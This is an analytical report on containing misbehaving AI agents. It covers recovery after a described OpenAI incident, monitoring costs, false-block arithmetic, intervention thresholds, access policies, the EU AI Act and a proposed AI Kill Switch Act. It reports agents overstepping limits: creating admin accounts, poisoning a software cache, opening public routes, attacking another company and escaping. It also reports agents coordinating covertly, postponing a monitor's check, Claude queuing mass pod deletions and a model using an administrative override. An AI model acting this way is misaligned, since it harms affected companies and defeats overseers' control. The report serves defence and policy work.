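Agents can leave a lot to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Agents had also opened public routes into OpenAI's cloud systems, potentially exposing part of its research infrastructure to the internet. On another company's service, they had used a customer's account to store credentials and attack files.

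Some of what the agents left behind could have caused harm even after every agent had stopped. For example, one agent had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with its own to try to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Other effects can't be undone. When the long-running model published its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and several later record-breaking entries cite the model's work. In this case the leak helped other researchers. If the model had published a customer's data, closing the submission would not have undone that leak either.

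### Restoring access

To restart an agent safely, responders first need to find out how it exceeded its rights and what it changed. They can then close that route, remove the accounts and jobs it created, replace any credentials it could have read, and rebuild affected machines from copies made before the incident. Signing keys need particular attention because they can be used to restore old access.

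OpenAI's first recovery in July skipped part of this work. OpenAI restarted cyber tests two days after taking Artifactory offline, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the message board. A day after the restart, agents were online again. A longer investigation might not have found the flaw the agents used, but it could have shown that they were working together to look for one.

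The models had also changed. Some of the agents that built the second message board had been in training while the first was available, and rebuilding a server doesn't remove what a model learned from using it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it, and moved copies of the research model into restricted storage.

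The second recovery was more gradual. OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each kind of work separately. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research in the move to the new environments. In mid-August, many Astra tasks were still on hold until they met the new requirements, and OpenAI had not automatically cleared even lower-risk cyber tests to restart.

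Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve their return. This is sensible because a team that wants to resume its experiment may be too quick to accept that a problem is fixed.

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

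## How much speed does protection cost, and how severe should an automatic response be?

Pausing the training of a frontier model to contain a threat is expensive, but routine protection has drawbacks too. A check can delay an action, use computing power, block harmless work or leave an agent waiting for a person. Stopping an agent can also waste the work it has already done.

### Delay at each action

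Fixed checks written in ordinary code add very little delay. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that applies such checks first and sends only some actions to a language model. The fixed checks took less than 10 milliseconds per task, while each call to the model took 1.2 seconds. An average task had two actions to check, so sending both to the model would have added 2.4 seconds. The defence sent only 3.1% of actions to the model, which cut the average delay to 0.073 seconds per task.

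Using a model to check every action adds more delay. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call, or about 7% of the total time on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step, adding about 42% to the agent's own 3.75 seconds. A simpler guard, LlamaGuard-3-8B, took only 0.15 seconds but returned only "safe" or "unsafe". The *SAFETY SENTRY* guard also gives a reason and can ask the user a question, which may save the user time later.

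These percentages would probably be lower in everyday coding. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. An average request took 4.3 minutes and 8.8 calls to the model, so adding 1.57 seconds to each call would lengthen it by about 14 seconds, or 5%. Much of the time went to slow tools, with the 4% of tool calls that ran for over a minute accounting for 85% of all tool time. But the model had a median of about 119,000 tokens of earlier text at each step, and a guard that read all of it would be slower than these tests suggest.

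Defences that change how the agent works, as well as checking its actions, can be much slower. *ToolFence* (2026) compared whole-task times on 200 AgentDojo cases. An unprotected agent took 6.3 seconds, ToolFence took 10.3 and CaMeL took 81.7. CaMeL calls a model repeatedly to write and run code for each task, whereas ToolFence uses ordinary code for calls that match its plan and a model only for the rest. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured 1.2 times the unprotected runtime for Progent, 3.7 times for its own defence and 7.3 times for Drift. Both papers were testing their own system against rivals.

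A monitor that runs alongside an agent doesn't delay it, but may detect harmful actions only after they have happened. METR and Redwood Research found a worse version of this problem when they tested the monitoring OpenAI used until 21 July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

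### Computing and research time

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, though the increase varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total increase. If OpenAI monitored half of the compute it uses to run models, for example, the overall increase would be 10%.

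Checking in stages saves computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, starting with the detectors that need the least computing power. Threats that the first layer misses may not reach the better layers after it. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors didn't flag, because it is still evaluating whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

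Anthropic's classifier uses a similar approach on a smaller scale. Its second stage receives almost the same input as the first, so the provider can reuse most of the processing. Anthropic says the extra token use is small, and in August it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for it.

OpenAI may have lost more from delayed research than from the monitoring itself. The company says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

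### Waiting for a person

Manual approval delays an agent far more than a classifier does if the user has walked away. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer article on Anthropic's Claude site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three pull requests for the morning. It could not have kept working that long if it had needed approval at midnight.

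Fewer interruptions don't necessarily produce more useful work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but these users chose auto mode. They may already have been more productive, or had more work suited to long unattended runs. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

Waiting can also increase computing costs. Model providers temporarily store the processed text of a session, and reusing it costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found that most failures to reuse stored text happened between the model's final answer and the user's next message, because people often took longer to reply than the provider kept the text. An approval prompt left unanswered for long enough probably has the same effect.

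### The arithmetic of false blocks

Anthropic's published false-block rate of 0.4%, measured on its employees' tool calls, sounds negligible. Over a long session it isn't. If each of n harmless calls has an independent chance f of a false block, then

expected false blocks = n × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 500 calls, this gives 500 × 0.004 = 2 expected false blocks and about an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). The table applies the same calculation to the session lengths that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded.

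| Session | Tool calls | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Longer than 90% of sessions | 176 | 0.7 | 51% |
| Worked example | 500 | 2 | 87% |
| Longer than 99% of sessions | 1,438 | 5.8 | Over 99% |

If a false block ended the session and the user had to start over, only about 13% of attempts at a 500-call task would finish. On average, the user would need more than seven attempts and about 1,600 tool calls to complete the task. The sessions most likely to fail would also be the most expensive to lose. Half of the recorded sessions cost $0.61 or less at list prices, but the top 1% cost at least $178 each.

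Auto mode lets Claude try another way after a block, so Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. At that rate, the same task would take about 502 calls. Some retries will fail too, but even several per block would take far fewer calls than starting over. In a scripted run, however, auto mode ends the run if Claude reaches the limit on refused actions.

The table probably overstates the problem for Claude Code, because many of the recorded calls were file reads and edits that its classifier never checks. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a payroll and benefits software company, included a refusal, whether right or wrong. False blocks may also cluster around particular commands, in which case fewer sessions would have any but some would have several.

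### How friction weakens security

People who find a check too slow often turn it off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

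Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI similarly allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

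A stricter check can therefore protect less if users bypass it more often. In an invented example, one check catches 95% of dangerous actions, but users bypass it in a quarter of their sessions, so it catches about 71% overall. A milder check catches 85%, and users bypass it in only 5% of sessions, so it catches about 81%. This assumes that danger is spread evenly across sessions, which may be wrong. Some people bypass checks only inside a disposable sandbox, where that is reasonable, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 25% did so.

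False alarms wear down security staff in a similar way. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for all its workloads. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reach staff during working hours, and paging for internal Codex use is switched off. The July attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations, not training, and took place mostly over a weekend. If the working-hours limit applies to evaluations, an alert about a similar attack might wait until Monday.

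### When an intervention is worth it

A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he weighs the time auto mode saves him against how catastrophic a mistake would be. A company can express the same tradeoff as a formula and use it to decide how likely a threat should be before software intervenes.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Let C be the cost of intervening when it is false, and H the harm avoided by intervening when it is real, after subtracting the disruption that the intervention causes. Intervening is better than doing nothing if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

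p × H > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + H)

A cheap response to a serious threat therefore needs very little certainty. The figures below are invented to illustrate the range.

| Response | C | H | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $20 | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| Revoke one agent's credentials | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Revoke credentials across the company | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

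p depends on how rare threats are as well as on the detector's accuracy. In the first section's invented stream of 10,000 tool calls, the check raised nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms were real. With the costs in the table, a p of 8% amply justifies pausing the agent or revoking its credentials, but not revoking everyone's.

The pause allows time to gather more evidence. If a second check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the probability rises to about 89%, well above the threshold for a company-wide revocation. Two models that read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes, so a second alarm from network records would be stronger evidence than one from another model.

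H must also count only the harm that the response would still prevent. Once a pause has stopped the agent, revoking its credentials helps only if somebody else has copied them. If the pause reduced the remaining harm in the company-wide case from $200,000 to $50,000, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. If the data has already left the company, even a severe response may prevent little harm.

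The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. A company can measure how long a paused task takes to restart, but it can rarely measure the cost of a breach that didn't happen. Errors in that estimate matter less for pausing one agent. Even if H were $2,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold would be about 1%, still far below the 8% in the example. For a company-wide revocation, if H were a tenth of the estimate, the threshold would rise from 20% to about 71%, so an automatic decision would depend heavily on a guess.

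### Harm while a person decides

Leaving the decision to a person has a price if the agent keeps working in the meantime. Let h be the harm a real threat does per minute and t the number of minutes until the person decides. If the person will then decide correctly, an immediate automatic pause saves only the harm done during the wait. It is worth it when

p > C / (C + h × t)

Suppose a threat does $100 of harm a minute and an unnecessary pause costs $20. If someone will respond within a minute, software should pause the agent before they do only if the probability of a real threat is above 17%. If a response will take 30 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.7%. Automatic pauses are therefore most valuable at night and at weekends, when people are slowest to respond.

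While OpenAI's responders worked towards a shutdown on 19 July, agents read an average of nearly three secrets a minute. At that pace, an automatic pause after 30 minutes would have cut the total from 956 to about 90. OpenAI is now building a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Its existing rule sets the same limit but relies on staff to carry out the pause.

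However, a pause costs more the longer it lasts. Twenty dollars might be a fair price for stopping an agent for five minutes while its user is at the keyboard. If software had wrongly paused Nuro's overnight agent at 11 p.m., the engineer would have lost six hours of its work. When an agent runs unattended for a long time, a false alarm therefore costs more, and a real threat can do more harm before anyone notices.

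### False alarms as a means of attack

Fast automatic responses also give attackers a new target. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make a safeguard block legitimate requests. The attacker either adds text that triggers a false alarm or corrupts the examples used to train the safeguard. These attacks do harm by denying service, even if the attacker steals nothing and gets no harmful action past the check.

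The same idea could work against an agent that reads support tickets. An attacker could send a ticket containing an obvious injection, and the monitor might raise an alarm even if the agent ignores it. If every alarm triggered a company-wide revocation, one ticket could stop the company's work, and ten would cost $500,000 at the invented cost of $50,000 each. p would also be misleading, because the attacker can produce as many false alarms as they like.

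Stopping an agent can do damage even when there is no attacker, for example if the agent has deleted a supplier's old payment record but not yet created the new one. An incident inside Anthropic shows how large that damage could be. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but an emergency response with the power to stop 2,000 pods could do much the same damage if a false alarm triggered it.

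These are good arguments against making severe responses automatic, but they are much weaker against mild ones. An attacker gains little from a false alarm that pauses one agent for a few minutes. The pause also preserves the agent's work, so a person can resume it at a safe point. Software can therefore start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding back an email or removing write access, and move on to steps that are harder to reverse, such as deleting an agent's environment, only as the evidence gets stronger.

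A company can also limit how much a single alarm can stop. OpenAI does something like this for customers who use its most cyber-capable models with tools. Its monitor can pause the conversation that caused concern and alert a business customer, but it doesn't routinely refer the case to OpenAI's reviewers. An attacker who deliberately triggers that monitor interrupts only one conversation. Similarly, an alarm about a support agent could pause that agent and its sub-agents, while a wider pause would require a separate signal or a person's decision.

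Such a limit would be dangerous if it capped the total number of agents that software could pause. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a cap of 50 automatic pauses would have left most of them running. A better rule would let software pause any agent whose own behaviour justified it, however many agents that affected. An attacker could still send bad tickets to hundreds of agents, so the company also needs a quick way to resume work and staff on duty to use it.

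## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

Staff can stop or resume an agent quickly only if they already know they have the authority. Companies set out who has that authority in their access policies. They have a lot of freedom in writing these policies, because most official guidance on agents is advisory and AI-specific laws barely cover which systems an agent may access.

### What an organisation's own policy must settle

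According to a commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, an agent can't be held liable, so the organisations and people that designed, deployed and operated it are responsible for any damage. Every head of security should therefore know who owns each agent, what business purpose it serves, which data and tools it can reach, and who can stop or reverse its actions. The table shows how a policy might set out these details for Maya's invoice agent.

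| Decision | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts owns the agent and reviews its rights every three months |
| Granting or raising rights | The manager of each service grants access to it, for a stated purpose and with an expiry date |
| Separation of duties | Nobody can approve their own request, and no agent can approve a request for more rights |
| Emergency access | Two named engineers can open a sealed administrator account for one hour |
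| Stopping | Maya, the owner or anyone on security duty can pause the agent without asking first |
| Restarting | The owner and a member of the security team must both agree |

The agent's owner should be whoever holds a specified permanent role. If the policy names a particular employee, and that person leaves the company, the agent may keep its access with nobody responsible for reviewing it.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that, where feasible, a protection should need two keys held by different people. For permissions, this means one person makes the request and another approves it. If Maya wants her agent to issue refunds, the manager of the refund system should decide, so a thief who takes over Maya's account can't both request the permission and approve it. This separation can be weaker when an agent writes the request and a model reviews it, because the same hidden instruction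 could mislead both. The commentary recommends human approval for any change of permissions.

Emergency access is for problems that arise when the normal approver is unavailable, such as a payment failure at 2 a.m. The agent should not be able to use it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a model that encountered a brief outage went straight to an administrative override, and it would probably treat an emergency account the same way. Each use should alert the security team, and someone who wasn't involved should review it the next day.

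Pausing an agent should require fewer people than restarting it, because a premature restart restores an unsafe agent's access. A policy may reserve termination for people who know how to reverse a half-finished change.

None of these rules works if it exists only in the agent's prompt. According to the commentary, a network that makes internet access impossible counts as a control, but an instruction not to use the internet does not.

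### Advice from cyber agencies, NIST and OWASP

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends never granting agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents for much more than that, for example by letting coding agents work on live systems.

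The agencies define "privilege compromise" as an agent gaining more access than its function requires. This is broader than the definition in the first section, which is based on the rights an agent has been assigned, because it also covers an administrator granting too much access, even if the agent never uses the excess.

The guidance describes an invented scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. In another scenario, a support agent relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up, so an attacker can use an approval that should no longer apply. The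 guidance treats checking permissions only at start-up as a design flaw and favours checking them at each call.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice suggesting live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and ways to interrupt or halt agents when necessary. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists other recommendations, including human approval for high-impact actions and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. These documents impose no legal duties, but they could matter after an incident. According to the SC Media commentary, courts and regulators are likely to ask whether the risk was foreseeable, and a company would struggle to argue that it wasn't if a warning had been published.

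The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project on agents inside companies. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, how a user can delegate authority to an agent, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. They propose to build on existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, and to leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples, which companies could choose to follow.

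That guide doesn't exist yet. In November 2026, NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still called it a potential project. NIST has published a summary of the comments it received and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. In a separate post based on those comments, NIST warns companies against going back to outdated security practices in the rush to adopt agents, and notes that identity management has had many of these problems for decades.

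The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of common software risks that many security teams use as checklists. The third entry in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". It covers agents that inherit too many rights through delegation, keep credentials in memory from one task to the next, or act as "confused deputies" by misusing their own rights on behalf of less privileged agents. It also covers permissions that were valid when a workflow began but not when the agent acts. OWASP recommends giving agents short-lived rights limited to the task, checking permissions again at each privileged step, and requiring human approval for privilege escalation. The list is voluntary, although a customer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

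### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its requirement for a stop function covers only high-risk systems. These include AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Maya's invoice agent and most coding agents would probably fall outside this category.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state". For an agent, this plausibly means reaching a safe stopping point, not just cutting off the model. The article doesn't require software to stop the system automatically or set a time limit for stopping it.

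An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The compliance deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can already require providers of general-purpose models, which most agents run on, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Next Web reports that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

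Article 93 is designed for models that are unsafe to sell, and would be a slow way to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which could take far longer than the 13 hours agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Withdrawing a model from the market also has no obvious effect on a research model that its developer has never offered to anyone.

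### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the federal government order the shutdown of AI systems it covers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover a system only if its development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

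These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or switching customers to an earlier version.

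The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

| Covered incident | Does it require actual damage? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction | No |
| Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
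| It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend ("loss of control") | No |

The last kind is very broad. One of the bill's examples is a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that edits its own settings file to get past a blocked command. The company would then have to report it to the department within 15 days of finding out. The order would have to be proportionate, so a small incident shouldn't lead to a full shutdown.

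The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) questions whether the bill would reach an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended once agents began attacking another company. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

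The company, not the government, would operate the switch. After an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Daily fines could reach $2 million for ordinary violations and $20 million for violating the emergency provisions.

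The bill is not law. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

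### Would the bill help?

Supporters of a federal kill switch bill argue that no US law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says customers will trust agents that developers can stop, and compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office also argues that a clearer legal power is needed because the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. But every trigger in the bill describes something a system has done, so dangerous abilities alone wouldn't justify an order.

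Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government very probably couldn't use such a law immediately to stop a cyber intrusion. The July timeline supports his view, because OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended, so officials wouldn't have known in time which company to send an order to.

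This objection is weaker against the duty to build a shutdown capability, because a company could use one without waiting for an order. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which shows that even a leading developer can lack a reliable one. However, the bill doesn't mention regular tests of the switch, and its duties might not cover a research model still in training, like the one that escaped in that incident.

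Thierer also fears that companies would do no more than the government's minimum, that officials could abuse a power over communications technology, and that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones. Reason cites the American commercial drone industry as an example of the last risk, saying that years of approvals and paperwork held it back. The comparison isn't close, because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. The risk of abuse is more serious, because an order takes effect before any court reviews it and the loss-of-control definition is loose enough to give officials a lot of discretion.

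Reason also describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The incident clearly helped draw attention to the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A shutdown could also disrupt businesses that depend on the model. Switching them to an earlier version would help, but under the bill the department only has to consider requiring that.

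### Limits, automatic responses and deadlines

The table compares these rules with OpenAI's own policy for alerts about its most critical security boundaries.

| Rule | Binding? | Limits rights in advance? | Requires an automatic response? | Time limit for stopping an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint agency guidance | No | Recommends it | No | None required |
| NIST's agent project | No | Asks how to do it | No | None |
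| OWASP's privilege entry | No | Recommends it | No | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No, a person must be able to stop the system | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Since August 2026 | No | No | None fixed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, still a bill | No | No, the company acts on an order | No fixed number of minutes or hours |
| OpenAI's alert policy | Only as a company rule | No | No, staff carry out the pause | 30 minutes, unless staff show the alarm is false |

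The advice is mostly about limiting a system's access beforehand, while the laws and the bill are mostly about being able to stop it afterwards. A company could therefore comply with both provisions of the EU Act and still give Maya's agent a permanent key to everything in her account. Other laws might penalise the result, such as data protection law if the agent leaked customers' details, but they wouldn't specify which access rights to withhold.

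Lawmakers have some reason to avoid a fixed deadline, because a safe stop may take seconds for an agent that summarises documents and much longer for one that is moving payment records. A company knows its own agents, so its policy can be more exact. For Maya's agent, the policy could require software to remove write access as soon as a serious alert arrives, and to pause the agent if nobody responds within ten minutes.
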